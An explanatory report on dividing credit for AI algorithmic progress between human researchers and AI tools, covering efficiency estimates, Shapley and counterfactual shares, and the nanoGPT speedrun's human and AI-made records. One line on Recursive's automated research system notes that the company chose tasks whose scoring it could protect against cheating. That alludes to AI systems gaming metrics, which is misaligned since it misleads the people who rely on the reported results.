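# How much of AI's algorithmic progress comes from human researchers and how much from AI assistance

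## What the question asks and how credit can be divided

Algorithmic progress in AI is improvement that lets a model reach the same performance with less training compute (the amount of calculation used in training). It can come from changes to the architecture (how the neural network is laid out), the optimiser (the rule that adjusts the network as it learns), the data or the training method. A developer can also make a better model without any new idea, by buying more chips and training for longer. Gains from algorithms and compute multiply, so a company that doubles its compute and finds methods that need half as much can match what would previously have taken four times its original compute.

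Until recently, people did almost all of the research behind such improvements. Since 2025, coding agents (AI systems that write, run and correct code over many steps with limited human input) have written much of the code and run many of the experiments. People still choose most of the research directions. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a report on its own research organisation, people there set the priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide what to scale up.

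The share of algorithmic progress credited to human researchers and to AI depends partly on measurement and partly on what credit means. Forecasters care about this split because of a feedback loop in which better AI may speed up the search for better algorithms, and better algorithms make better AI. Whitfill and Cunningham, researchers at METR, which measures what AI systems can do, consider the effect of better models on the rate of algorithmic progress the most uncertain link in that loop.

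### What goes into algorithmic progress

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) treats one algorithm as twice as good as another if it gets the same benchmark result with half the compute. The compute-equivalent gain of an improvement is the factor by which compute would have had to grow to match its benefit, so halving the compute needed is a gain of 2. The study covers only pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. It leaves out later refinements such as fine-tuning, which a broader count of algorithmic progress would include.

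Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, put the same idea into symbols. Algorithmic efficiency, A, is the inverse of the training compute needed for a given level of capability. Capability depends on the product A × T, where T is the training compute used. Researchers call this product effective compute. A and T may not be as separable as this formula suggests. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) presents evidence that many measured gains may result from growing compute, because some improvements help only in large models.

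To improve an algorithm, someone has to have an idea, write the code and test it. Testing research ideas takes a lot of computing power, known as experiment compute. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that final training runs took 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024, while the other 90% went on training that did not directly shape a released model. Running coding agents takes chips too. Progress also depends on research judgement, often called taste, which is the ability to choose problems, pick promising experiments, know which results to trust and drop dead ends.

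AI also contributes in ways that have little to do with helping researchers work. *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D* points to models that supervise the training of other models and models that generate training data. These models serve more as inputs to training than as assistants, so a study that times researchers at work will miss much of their contribution.

### One optimiser, followed through six phases

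Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) gives a more detailed list of the work. Epoch AI is a research institute that tracks trends in AI, and O\*NET is a database of the tasks that make up about 1,000 American jobs. Its researchers found O\*NET's entries far too coarse for work at a leading AI company, so they listed over sixty tasks of their own and sorted them into six phases: decide, design, build, run, analyse and communicate. To see what happens in each phase, suppose a team thinks it has found a better optimiser.

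The team must first decide whether to pursue the idea. Other projects need the same people and chips, and cleaning the training data might be more useful. The team gives itself three weeks and will drop the idea if it has produced no results by then.

Design covers both the new update rule and the test of it. The team chooses which model sizes to try and decides how large a difference counts as a win. It also has to tune the old optimiser as much as the new one, or the comparison will be worthless.

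Then it writes code that applies the rule across hundreds of chips without wasting time passing data between them, and scripts that launch the tests and record the results.

The run phase consists of a few hundred small training runs. A person or an AI agent watches for any run in which the prediction error rises sharply instead of falling, and restarts the job after a chip fails. Epoch AI includes monitoring runs, maintaining the hardware, and keeping the company's live services stable in this phase. The optimiser test needs only the first two.

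When the team analyses the results, the new optimiser seems to reach the same error with 20% less compute, a compute-equivalent gain of 1 ÷ 0.8, or 1.25. But this gain may come from a badly chosen setting in the old optimiser, or it may shrink as models grow and vanish at full scale.

The remaining steps are to explain the finding to the people who own the next large training run and persuade them. They then decide whether to risk an expensive run on it.

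In this example, a coding agent could plausibly do nearly all of the building and most of the running, accounting for most of the hours and almost every line of code. If the team had picked a useless update rule, all that work would have yielded nothing. But without the agent, the team might have tested the rule at two model sizes instead of six and trusted a result it should have thrown out. OpenAI similarly observes that a failure at any step of its own research can hold up the whole process.

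It also matters whether the agent assists the researcher or replaces them. An agent assists when the researcher asks it for a piece of code, reads the code and fits it into their own test. It replaces the researcher when someone can ask whether the new optimiser beats the old one and, without further involvement, get an answer they can act on. Most real use falls between the two, and Epoch AI rates each task from 0 (AI adds nothing) to 5 (AI works with little or no human involvement). Cunningham and colleagues call research automatable once AI can autonomously make improvements at least equal to those of human researchers at the same cost, but they note that slow adoption or regulation could still keep people in the job.

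### Faster coding, faster researchers, faster progress

Claims that AI has made research "three times faster" can refer to different things. The coding speed-up is how many times more code of equal value a person produces per hour with AI than without it. Researcher uplift is how many times more research that person produces with AI, counting all their tasks and holding compute fixed. The progress speed-up is how many times faster algorithmic progress is because of AI.

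Take a researcher who codes for 20 hours of a 40-hour week and spends the other 20 reading, thinking and talking to colleagues. AI makes the coding four times as fast. The same week's research now takes 5 + 20 = 25 hours, so a coding speed-up of 4 has become a researcher uplift of 40 ÷ 25, or 1.6. If coding took no time at all the uplift would still be only 2. (This assumes that every piece of research needs the same mix of code and other work. People can shift towards whatever has become cheap, which changes the sum.)

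Even the figure of 1.6 doesn't apply to progress, because the researcher's experiments still have to wait for the same chips. *A breakdown of AI capability levels focused on AI R&D labor acceleration* defines a fivefold acceleration of labour as help worth as much to an AI company as having its employees work five times faster. It notes that research won't necessarily go five times faster as a result, since labour is only one input. Kwa (2026), also at METR, separates serial uplift, which is worth as much as speeding up every researcher, from parallel uplift, which is worth as much as hiring more of them. The two can differ a good deal, because ten people can't always finish in one week what one person would finish in ten weeks.

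The words "of equal value" in the definition of the coding speed-up also matter, because someone who finishes tasks three times as fast may be finishing tasks that weren't worth doing before. METR (2026) surveyed technical workers about speed and value separately because it expects changes in speed to overstate changes in value.

### Three ways to divide the credit

The simplest way to divide credit is by share of the work, measured in lines of code, hours or tasks. OpenAI reports that by mid-August 2026 its research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, so agents accounted for about 76% of the combined workdays (3.1 ÷ 4.1). Such figures are fairly easy to collect and track how much people delegate, but eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* notes that this one doesn't show how many researchers the agents could replace. Some of the work also would never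 have been done without agents. Epoch AI, in an analysis of contributors to OpenAI's public Codex repository, treats the estimated human effort behind AI-assisted code as only an upper bound on time saved, because without AI the engineers would have built less or built differently.

A contributor's counterfactual share is the part of current progress that would be missing without that contributor. If progress is s times as fast with AI as without it, removing AI would leave 1/s of the current pace, so AI's share is 1 − 1/s. A speed-up of 2 gives a share of 50%, and a speed-up of 1.1 gives about 9%.

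Counterfactual shares of credit may not add up to the whole. *Shapley values* (Sempere, 2019), an essay on crediting donors and charities, illustrates this with the invention of calculus. Newton and Leibniz invented it independently, so without either man, the other would still have invented it. Each therefore has a counterfactual impact of zero, and nobody gets credit for calculus. When two contributors are both indispensable, each can claim all the credit.

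The Shapley share, from cooperative game theory, avoids this. It is the average amount a contributor adds on joining the group, taken over every possible order in which the contributors could join. The shares always sum to 100%, contributors who add the same amount to every possible group get equal credit, and a contributor who never adds anything gets none. Ho and colleagues have already used this method to divide the gains in language models between compute and algorithms, because their model was non-linear and there was no simpler way to split them.

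These measures can give very different results. In an invented example, people working alone would produce 1 unit of algorithmic progress over some period, AI working alone would produce 0.1, and the two together produce 1.5.

Without AI, the total falls from 1.5 to 1, so AI's counterfactual share is 0.5 ÷ 1.5, or 33%. Without people, it falls from 1.5 to 0.1, so the human share is 1.4 ÷ 1.5, or 93%. The two shares sum to 127% because much of the progress needs both people and AI, and each share includes that part in full.

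Shapley shares average what each party adds over the two possible orders. AI adds 0.1 if it comes first and 0.5 if it comes second, for an average of 0.3. People add 1 if they come first and 1.4 if second, for an average of 1.2. AI's share of the 1.5 total is therefore 20%, and people's share is 80%.

Now suppose that people worked 100 hours during the period and agents ran for 400. AI did 80% of the work measured in hours. It also caused a third of the progress, meaning that a third would not have happened without it, and a Shapley division gives it a fifth of the credit. All three figures are correct for this hypothetical laboratory, so any of them could be reported as AI's share.

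The figure for what AI could do alone does not affect AI's counterfactual share, but it strongly affects everything else in this arithmetic. The table varies only that figure, holding the figure for people alone at 1 and the joint total at 1.5.

| AI alone would produce | AI's counterfactual share | People's counterfactual share | AI's Shapley share | People's Shapley share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
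| 0.1 | 33% | 93% | 20% | 80% |
| 0.8 | 33% | 47% | 43% | 57% |
| 1.5 | 33% | 0% | 67% | 33% |

The progress speed-up is 1.5 in both the top and bottom rows, even though AI no longer needs people in the bottom row. We therefore can't tell from a measured speed-up how close AI is to doing the research by itself. Finding that out requires separate tests of what AI can discover and judge without help.

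Shapley shares also have a weakness. Sempere points out that they depend on how the contributors are grouped. If the people in the example are split into researchers and engineers, and neither group can achieve anything without the other, with or without AI, then AI's share drops from 20% to about 16%, although nothing in the laboratory has changed. Counting chips as another contributor would change the shares again.

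The counterfactual share depends on what "without AI" means, though not on grouping in this way. If the agents were suddenly removed, staff used to working with them might produce only 0.8 units, making AI's share 47%. A company that had never had agents would have hired more engineers and might have produced 1.2 units, making AI's share 20%. Nobody can observe either company, so every estimate of AI's counterfactual share relies on a guess about one of them.

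## Measuring algorithmic progress and tracing its sources

To estimate how fast algorithms improve, researchers collect data on the performance, training compute, and release dates of past models. They count any improvement that added compute can't explain as algorithmic progress.

### Reading a rate off past models

Ho and colleagues did this in 2024 for over 200 language models from 2012 to 2023. They measured performance by loss, a number that falls as a model gets better at predicting text. Their starting point was a formula that Hoffmann and colleagues had fitted to earlier training runs:

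L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, N is the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside the network) and D is the amount of training text. E is a loss that no model can get below, and the other letters are constants. Larger models and more text lower the loss.

Ho and colleagues then added the year as a variable, so that a later model behaves as if it had more parameters and more text than it really has. Both gains grow exponentially with time. Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters and D is the amount of text, so multiplying the two gains gives the gain in effective compute. If effective parameters doubled every 24 months and effective text every 12, effective compute would double every 8 months.

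They tried around 90 variants of the formula and tested each on models left out of the fitting. In their preferred variant, the compute needed for a given loss halves every 8.4 months, which they summarise as every 8 to 9 months. Extrapolated over 2014 to 2023, this trend gives a total gain of about 22,000×, while the physical compute used in training grew about a million-fold. They caution that no pair of models in their data shows a gain of even 10,000×.

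Using a Shapley analysis, they attribute 5–40% of the improvement in performance to algorithms and the rest to larger models and datasets. The range is wide mainly because the share depends on which two models they compare. Algorithms account for about 41% of the improvement from a simple recurrent network of 2012 to an LSTM of 2016 (long short-term memory, a network that reads text in sequence and carries a memory forward). They account for about 5% of the improvement from an early Transformer of 2018 to GPT-2 a year later.

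Estimates of algorithmic progress also depend on the choice of performance target. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* discusses an earlier measurement in image recognition, which found a 44-fold fall in the compute needed to match a 2012 model. Early models could have reached an easier target with a little more compute, which would make algorithms look unimportant. If the target were hard enough, early models might never reach it, and nearly all the progress would be attributed to algorithms.

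Newer models usually had both better algorithms and more compute, which makes their effects hard to separate. The formula also treats all developers as equally good at any given date. Whitfill has argued that this could badly bias the result. According to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, his correction could lower the estimated growth rate by up to a factor of nine.

### Why later estimates are higher

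Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, replaced text prediction with a broader measure. They combined 38 benchmarks into a single capability scale and placed 179 models on it. They then assumed that

capability = k × log(compute) + b

where k is how much capability extra compute buys and b is the quality of the algorithms. To find k they needed models that differed in compute but not in method, and they had enough data for only three such families, all versions of Meta's LLaMA. The average k was 0.168. Among the most capable models at each date, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given capability fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

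This result is very sensitive to k. The LLaMA 2 models give a k of 0.20 and a rate of 4× a year, while the LLaMA 3.1 models give 0.12 and 20×. A lower k means that compute adds less capability, so algorithms must explain more of the improvement. The estimate of k for the whole field rests on twelve models, in three families of four. Ho, Denain and colleagues distrust the LLaMA 3.1 figure but found no good reason to drop it.

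The highest estimates are for a different quantity, which is how quickly the compute needed to match an existing capability falls once some model has reached it. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), estimates this by tracking the least compute any model has needed so far to reach each level on a benchmark index. The median rate across levels is 16× a year, and a weighted average gives about 60×.

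Developers can match a leading model more easily than they could have built it first, because they know that the goal is reachable and can train on text generated by that model, a technique called distillation. Their compute total doesn't include the compute that produced the leading model. Unlike the 2024 study, the MIRI figures also include post-training, in which developers teach a model to follow instructions or reason.

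A commenter on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* objected that two inefficient models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, were driving the result. Without them, the weighted average fell to 44× and the median stayed at 16×, and the commenter withdrew that claim. The commenter also objected that rates for individual capability levels ranged from about 2× to 30,000× a year. This seems harder to answer, because such a wide range makes any average hard to trust.

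| Estimate | What it tracks | Fall in compute needed per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | Text prediction, pre-training only | 3× | 1.5× to 64× |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues | Most capable models at each date | 6× | 1× to 50× |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues | Models with the best algorithms at each date | 9× | 3× to 40× |
| MIRI, overall guess | Catching up with an existing capability | 20× | 2× to 200× |
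| Epoch AI, best guess | All training, including post-training | 10× | 2× to 50× |

The top range is a 95% interval that Epoch AI reports after updating the data, the next two show the spread across the LLaMA families, and the last two are 80% intervals based partly on judgement.

People inside the companies have better data, but they may count differently. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's CEO, guessed in 2025 that algorithms and efficiency work together contributed about 4× a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), an essay by a self-described non-expert, suggests there is some double-counting. Suppose a company buys more chips and the share of their capacity that it can use drops from 60% to 40%. If its engineers then get that share back to 60%, they could call this a 1.5× algorithmic gain, but anyone who has already counted the new chips as compute growth would be counting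 the same improvement twice.

### Taking a modern model apart

These estimates all work backwards from finished models, so they don't show which inventions produced the gains. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach and colleagues at MIT tried to find out by experiment. They took a small modern Transformer with 3.6 million parameters, replaced one component at a time with an older version, and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss.

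Most of the gains were small. A newer activation function (the rule that determines each unit's output) gave a 1.17-fold gain, and a newer way of encoding word order gave a 1.44-fold gain. Moving the step that keeps the network's internal values in a stable range gave 1.87, and the choice of optimiser gave 1.67. Different schedules for the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the network, made almost no difference.

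Multiplying all the separate estimates, including the one for the move from LSTM to Transformer, predicts a gain of 21.7×, but Gundlach and colleagues measured only 7.9× when they compared the complete modern Transformer with an LSTM. They suggest that swapping parts one at a time exaggerates what each new part contributed, because an old part performs worse in a modern model than it did among the parts it was designed to work with.

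They then included published estimates for improvements they hadn't tested: about 2× for mixture-of-experts designs, 3× for better data and 1.6× for better ways of splitting text into tokens. The combined estimate was roughly 76×, about 290 times smaller than the 2024 study's 22,000×.

To look for the missing gains, the team trained LSTMs and Transformers at a range of sizes. According to the fitted curves, ten times more compute removes about 19% of a Transformer's avoidable loss but only 14% of an LSTM's. The Transformer's compute advantage therefore widened from 7.9× at an easy loss target to 29× at a harder one. An early-style Transformer, with four later refinements removed, improved with added compute at almost the same rate as the modern one.

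Extending these curves to about 10²² operations, the compute of a typical notable model in 2023, gives a total gain of 3,360×. The move from LSTM to Transformer contributes a factor of 352, and Chinchilla scaling, which corrects the balance of model size and data, contributes a factor of 3.7. Everything else contributes a factor of 2.6. On a logarithmic scale, where multiplied gains add, the Transformer accounts for 72% of the total and the two changes together account for 88%.

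That leaves about 6.5× of the 22,000× estimate unexplained, which might come from better data, inventions nobody tested or error in the curves. If the difference between the two slopes is off by 25%, the total could be anywhere from 485× to 35,860×, even with the curves fixed to match a loss measured in the experiments. The two large changes still account for most of the gain in those cases.

MIT FutureTech's *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, which summarizes an earlier version of the paper, extrapolated to 2025 compute instead. Epoch AI put that version's total at over 20,000× and called its extrapolation across about five orders of magnitude heroic. The current version stops at a lower level of compute, but the criticism still largely applies.

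### When a gain grows with scale

Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* defines an improvement as scale-dependent if it reduces loss more, relative to earlier algorithms, when developers use more compute. Such improvements make it hard to divide credit between ideas and compute.

Suppose a new design needs a fifth of the compute of the old one in a small training run, and a fiftieth in a run 100 times as large. A company starts with the old design and 1 unit of compute. It ends with the new design and 100 units, which is equivalent to 5,000 units with the old design, so its effective compute has grown 5,000-fold.

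If the company adopts the design first, the design brings a 5× gain and growing the compute then brings 1,000×. If it grows the compute first, that brings 100× and the design then brings 50×. On a logarithmic scale, the design accounts for 19% of the total gain in the first case and 46% in the second. The difference is a factor of 10 that required both the design and the compute. A Shapley division splits this factor evenly and gives the design 32%, but nothing about the technology justifies an even split.

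The same effect can produce apparent progress in years when nobody invents anything. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* points out that if developers had switched to the Transformer in 2018 and then changed only the size of their models, the 2024 method would still have recorded algorithmic gains every year.

The measured rate also depends on the architecture used as the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a series of ever larger mixture-of-experts Transformers. Their efficiency advantage over LSTMs grows by about 63% a year, but their advantage over ordinary Transformers stays at 2×, so the growth rate is zero. Small developers also gain much less from the same inventions. With 10¹⁶ operations, the decade's progress might be worth only 20×, less than the 32× that Moore's law, the doubling of chip performance every two years, would have delivered over ten years.

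### How much of it is better data

The MIT experiments all used the same text, so they couldn't measure improvements in data. *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (Millidge, 2025) argues that improvements in data have mattered more than changes to the algorithms. Developers have moved from raw web pages to filtered and often machine-written text, and they spend heavily on it.

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, tested the claim by combining a publicly known model recipe from each year between 2019 and 2025 with a public dataset from each year. At 10¹⁹ operations, switching from the 2019 dataset to the 2025 one improved efficiency by 12×, and switching recipes improved it by 3.7×. Switching both improved it by 1.57× a year, or about 15× over the six years. That is about a third of the product of the two gains, so here too the separate estimates overstate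 the combined gain.

Much of the work on models went into keeping very large training runs from failing, which made more compute usable. A test on small models can't show this benefit, so Patel and Han don't conclude that the work was unimportant. They also expect careful data filtering to matter less for large models, which have room to absorb mediocre text.

A rough cost comparison gives a similar result for data. Andrej Karpathy's nanochat, a small open project, matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks for $73 of computing, compared with about $43,000 in 2019. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* offers one plausible breakdown of this 600-fold fall, based on guesses chosen to fit the total: 6× from cheaper hardware, 5× from learning algorithms, 2.5× from better use of the chips and 8× from data.

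Epoch AI thinks that better data and scale-dependent improvements both matter, and notes that capabilities improved during a recent year when training compute grew little. Data explains this more easily than scale does. The distinction matters for dividing credit between people and AI because researchers can often find data improvements by trying many filters and keeping the best. Patel and Han relay Ryan Greenblatt's comment that automated researchers could probably do this kind of testing.

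### Who found the large gains

Human researchers found the large gains described here.

Eight researchers, most of them at Google, introduced the Transformer in 2017. Earlier language models mostly read text in sequence, and some added attention, which lets a network draw directly on any earlier word. The Transformer dropped the sequential reading and relied on attention. The early evidence came from translation, where the Transformer matched a 2014 system with 61× less compute, according to a later comparison cited by Ho and colleagues. Evidence that its advantage grows with scale took longer to gather.

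Chinchilla scaling depended much more on measurement. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI published a rule for dividing compute between model size and data. For a tenfold increase in compute, it called for about 5.4 times as many parameters but only 1.9 times as much data. It was easy to suggest that this ratio might be wrong, but finding the right one took many training runs. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that both should grow at the same rate, about 3.2 times each. Later researchers traced the earlier error to the small size of Kaplan's models, a miscount of parameters and a poorly chosen training setting.

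Mixture-of-experts models contain many sub-networks and use only a few of them for each token. The idea goes back to work by Jacobs, Jordan, Nowlan and Hinton in 1991, but it had no convincing test at scale until 2017, when Noam Shazeer and colleagues at Google applied it to very large language models. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that it improves training efficiency by no more than about 2×. They relied on published comparisons because these models are hard to build and measure at small sizes.

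In reinforcement learning for reasoning, a model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. OpenAI released the first models of this kind in 2024. According to an estimate cited by Epoch AI, the gain on science and mathematics benchmarks was equivalent to using roughly 10× more training compute, though the models also use more compute per answer.

Reinforcement learning was an old idea by then, but Millidge points out that it started to work on language models partly because the underlying models had become good enough. A model that solves one problem in a million, rather than one in ten, almost never produces a success to learn from. The experiments that showed the method working would probably have failed on a model like GPT-2, however well designed they were.

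Ho, Denain and colleagues find that the capabilities of the best models rose almost twice as fast after April 2024 as before, although their method for detecting accelerations often finds false ones in simulated data. Coding agents were not yet doing much of the research then, so faster progress isn't by itself evidence that AI is speeding up its own development.

### Insight or access to compute

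One reading of this history is that the discoveries were due to cheap compute rather than to the researchers who made them. A commenter on the forum post *Algorithmic Improvement Is Probably Faster Than Scaling Now* argues that most clever innovations would not have happened if compute had stayed at its old price. In the commenter's view, researchers short of compute would have spent their time on small tweaks of no lasting value, and could not have run the trial and error that published papers leave out.

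Chinchilla scaling fits this account well. The mistake it corrected mattered little until training runs became very large, and finding it took a series of expensive runs. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* suggests that this is why the correction came only in 2022. Reasoning models also fit, since no one could test the idea properly without a strong base model. Epoch AI also quotes Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, as saying that many ideas look good at small scale and then fail at large scale.

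The Transformer fits less well. Gundlach and colleagues ran their final experiments, including the comparison with LSTMs, in three days on eight V100s, chips that Nvidia launched in 2017. A modest laboratory could have seen both the Transformer's advantage and the signs that it grows with size, if someone had thought of the design. More compute alone could not easily have produced the same result, because by the MIT extrapolation an LSTM would need hundreds of times more compute to match a Transformer at 2023 scale.

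This test benefits from hindsight because the MIT team knew which design to compare with the LSTM, whereas researchers in 2017 had to try it alongside others that failed. The cost of those failures is unknown. Even so, the largest gain in the reconstruction seems to have depended more on a good idea than on a large budget. An AI system that could propose ideas but test them only on small models might in principle have found the Transformer, but it would have struggled to find the Chinchilla correction or to show that reinforcement learning could teach reasoning.

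## Counting contributions one by one in the nanoGPT speedrun

Reconstructing progress from finished models can identify an invention as large as the Transformer, but it misses most small improvements and doesn't show who made them. AI companies know who made their own improvements but rarely publish the details. The nanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, has a list of who contributed what.

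Keller Jordan started the contest in 2024. Entrants use eight of Nvidia's H100 chips to train a model until its loss on a fixed sample of web text falls to 3.28. Karpathy had reached that loss in 45 minutes when he reproduced the smallest version of GPT-2 (124 million parameters). *Modded-NanoGPT* (Jordan, 2024) lists each record with its time, date, contributors and a short description of the change. Entrants may alter almost anything except the stream of training text. Because results vary a little from run to run, entrants must submit enough runs to show, at the 1% significance level, that their average loss meets the target.

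Most records build on the previous record's code, so the difference between consecutive times measures how much one change, or one bundle of changes, reduced training time. The list also names the contributor for each record.

### From 45 minutes to under 80 seconds

The time fell to 12 minutes by October 2024 and to 2.93 minutes by January 2025, at record 21. Jordan then tightened the timing rules, which raised that record's time to 3.00 minutes. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) puts the time at 1.4 minutes in April 2026, after 77 records. A record in May lowered it to 81.2 seconds, and an automated research system reportedly reached about 77 seconds in June.

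The 3-minute version trained on 0.73 billion tokens of text, while Karpathy's needed 10 billion. It processed only about 10% more text per minute, so nearly all of the fifteenfold speed-up to that point came from learning more per token.

### What people contributed

Muon, an optimiser that Jordan and Jeremy Bernstein introduced in October 2024, cut the training time from 31.4 to 24.9 minutes. Most of a network's parameters sit in matrices (grids of numbers), and at each training step the optimiser computes an update to add to each matrix. An update combines changes in several independent directions, and a number called a singular value gives the size of each change. If a few singular values are much larger than the rest, the update mostly changes the matrix in those few directions.

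Muon orthogonalises the update, which means that it keeps the directions but makes the pushes roughly equal. An exact calculation would take too long. Muon instead shrinks the update until no singular value exceeds 1, then applies the following formula to every singular value x five times over:

x → 3.4445x − 4.7750x³ + 2.0315x⁵

A singular value of 0.1 becomes 0.34, then 0.99, 0.71, 1.11 and finally 0.71. A value of 0.01 ends at 0.70, so a direction that started with a tenth of the push ends up with almost as much. The procedure needs only matrix multiplications, which the chips do very quickly, and according to Jordan it adds less than 2% to the training time.

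The idea came partly from theory. Bernstein and Laker Newhouse had suggested this kind of iteration in a paper on another optimiser, and Bernstein sent Jordan the draft. Jordan and his collaborators then worked out many of the details by experiment in an earlier speed contest on image recognition.

Another human record added U-Net skip connections, which carry values from layers in the first half of the network straight to layers in the second half. The pattern comes from a 2015 computer vision design. The record fell from 7.8 to 7.2 minutes, but the same entry also doubled the learning rate, so the list doesn't show how much each change contributed.

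Paired Head Attention, from January 2026, changed the attention mechanism. A Transformer layer runs several attention "heads" in parallel, and each compares tokens in its own way. The new method interleaves the data of two heads, which doubles the effective length of the sequence that attention works on.

Some of the largest gains came from techniques that people had invented elsewhere. A bundle that included ReLU² (an activation function) and QK-norm (which keeps attention scores in a stable range) cut the time from 22.3 to 15.2 minutes. FlexAttention, a tool for restricting which tokens attend to which, cut it from 7.2 to 5.03 minutes. Contributors still had to recognise that these techniques would help and make them fit, but in the speedrun they get credit for the whole gain and the original inventors get none.

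Jordan concedes that some tricks, such as softcapping, which limits how extreme the model's output scores can get, probably won't work in much larger models. To test this, he scaled the October 2024 code up to 1.5 billion parameters. The resulting model matched the largest GPT-2 on one benchmark for $233 of computing, against $576 for Karpathy's version, a 2.5-fold saving. On the small model, that month's code was already at least 3.4 times as fast as the baseline, so some of the advantage seems to have disappeared with size (though the two baselines aren't strictly comparable). Muon has scaled much better. Cunningham and Shetty point out that the developers of Kimi K2, a trillion-parameter model, adopted it.

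### Records made with AI

By April 2026, four records on the list were tagged as made with the help of AI systems. Cunningham and Shetty describe two. One, from the company Hiverge, replaced loops in the Python code with faster library calls and cut the training time by about 1.2%. The other, from a system called Locus, combined two operations so that the chip no longer had to write intermediate results to memory, which cut the time by about 0.9%.

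Both changes make the same calculation run faster without reducing the amount of calculation needed to reach the target, so they don't count as algorithmic progress on a strict definition. The same is true of many human records, including one that saved 8% by upgrading the PyTorch software library. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* roughly estimates the time saved by sixteen improvements, which adds up to 19 seconds from machine-learning changes and 9 seconds from engineering.

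A larger AI result followed in June 2026, when an automated system built by the company Recursive cut the time from 79.7 to 77.5 seconds, or 2.8%, according to BestHub's *Recursive AI's First Results*. A post by Wang (2026) gives the new time as 77.34 seconds. Recursive's *First Steps Toward Automated AI Research* says the company chose tasks like this because they have clear metrics, fairly little noise and scoring that it can protect against cheating. Much of the research inside an AI company lacks these features, so the speedrun probably suits automated systems better than the average research problem does.

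### Dividing the gain

Measuring credit in minutes saved would favour early contributors. The step from 45 to 31.4 minutes accounts for 31% of all the minutes saved by April 2026, whereas a 1% improvement to a 1.4-minute run saves less than a second. Defining each record's credit as ln(time before ÷ time after) gives equal credit for equal proportional gains. The credits add up to ln(45 ÷ 1.4), or about 3.47.

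| Change | Time before and after | Logarithmic gain | Share of 3.47 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned learning rate and rotary embeddings | 45 → 31.4 min | 0.360 | 10.4% |
| Muon | 31.4 → 24.9 min | 0.232 | 6.7% |
| ReLU², QK-norm and related changes | 22.3 → 15.2 min | 0.383 | 11.0% |
| U-Net skip connections, doubled learning rate | 7.8 → 7.2 min | 0.080 | 2.3% |
| FlexAttention | 7.2 → 5.03 min | 0.359 | 10.3% |
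| Hiverge and Locus together | savings of about 1.2% and 0.9% | 0.021 | 0.6% |

Muon's 6.7% is probably too low. Two later records improved Muon and spread its extra computation across the chips, and including them raises the figure to 14%. Jordan also estimates that Muon makes training about 1.5 times as efficient per token as the alternative, but the first record to use it made training only 1.26 times as fast. As with the Transformer, a component's measured value depends on the setup in which it is tested.

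AI's 0.6% share is also unfair because most of the gain came before AI systems were competing. None of the first 21 records lists an AI system as a contributor. From the re-timed record 21 onward, the time fell from 3.00 to 1.4 minutes, a drop of 0.76 in natural log terms, and the Hiverge and Locus records make up 2.8% of that. If the other two tagged records were about as large, AI's share would be around 5.5%.

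Records in this later period were small, whoever set them. The first 21 records cut the time by about 13% each on average, and the next 56 by about 1.4% each. The Hiverge and Locus records were therefore only slightly smaller than a typical record from this period. In January 2025, a human contributor had cut the time by about 5% just by lowering the softcap setting from 30 to 15, more than twice what the two AI records achieved together. There were more improvements left to find at that point, so the larger gain doesn't mean the softcap change took more skill.

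Adding Recursive's result brings AI's share since record 21 to about 6%. Recursive accounts for 52% of the most recent improvement, from 81.8 seconds in May 2026 to 77.5 in June. That window is very short and ends on an AI result, so the 52% reflects the choice of dates more than a trend.

### Help that no tag records

The May record shows that late gains have become hard to find and that AI help can easily go uncounted. *modded nanoGPT WR* (2026) describes how three Yale classmates tried a couple of dozen changes, most of which made training worse. Several new optimisers failed because they needed longer to warm up than the whole run lasts. Other changes did worse than settings that earlier contributors had tuned by hand for months.

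The one that worked came from a published method called Exclusive Self-Attention. When attention gathers information for a token, it returns some information that the token already carries, and the method subtracts this part. Subtracting all of it in three layers left the loss just above the target, so the students let the model learn how much to subtract in each attention head. They then extended the change to six layers, which improved the loss enough to cut 30 of the 1,440 scheduled training steps and lowered the record by 0.6 seconds.

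They found ideas in recent papers, on the leaderboard of another contest, and in research sessions with two leading models, Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. It isn't clear how much the models contributed, and a tag for AI-made records doesn't measure this well. Many other entrants have presumably used AI to write code or search the literature since 2025, so the tagged share is probably a low estimate of AI's involvement. It could still overstate the credit due to AI, since people built the systems and set them to work on code that other people had spent two years improving.

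### Giving agents the same task

*The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (Zhao, Magka and colleagues, 2025) uses the record list to test AI agents on 19 tasks. In each task, an agent receives the code of one record and has to reproduce the speed-up of the next. It gets either no hint or one of three kinds, ranging from pseudocode (an outline of the program in near-English) to a description like that in a research paper. The agents struggled even with detailed hints, and the best recovered less than half of the speed-up that people had achieved. In mid-2025, agents evidently still had trouble coding improvements that people had already devised.

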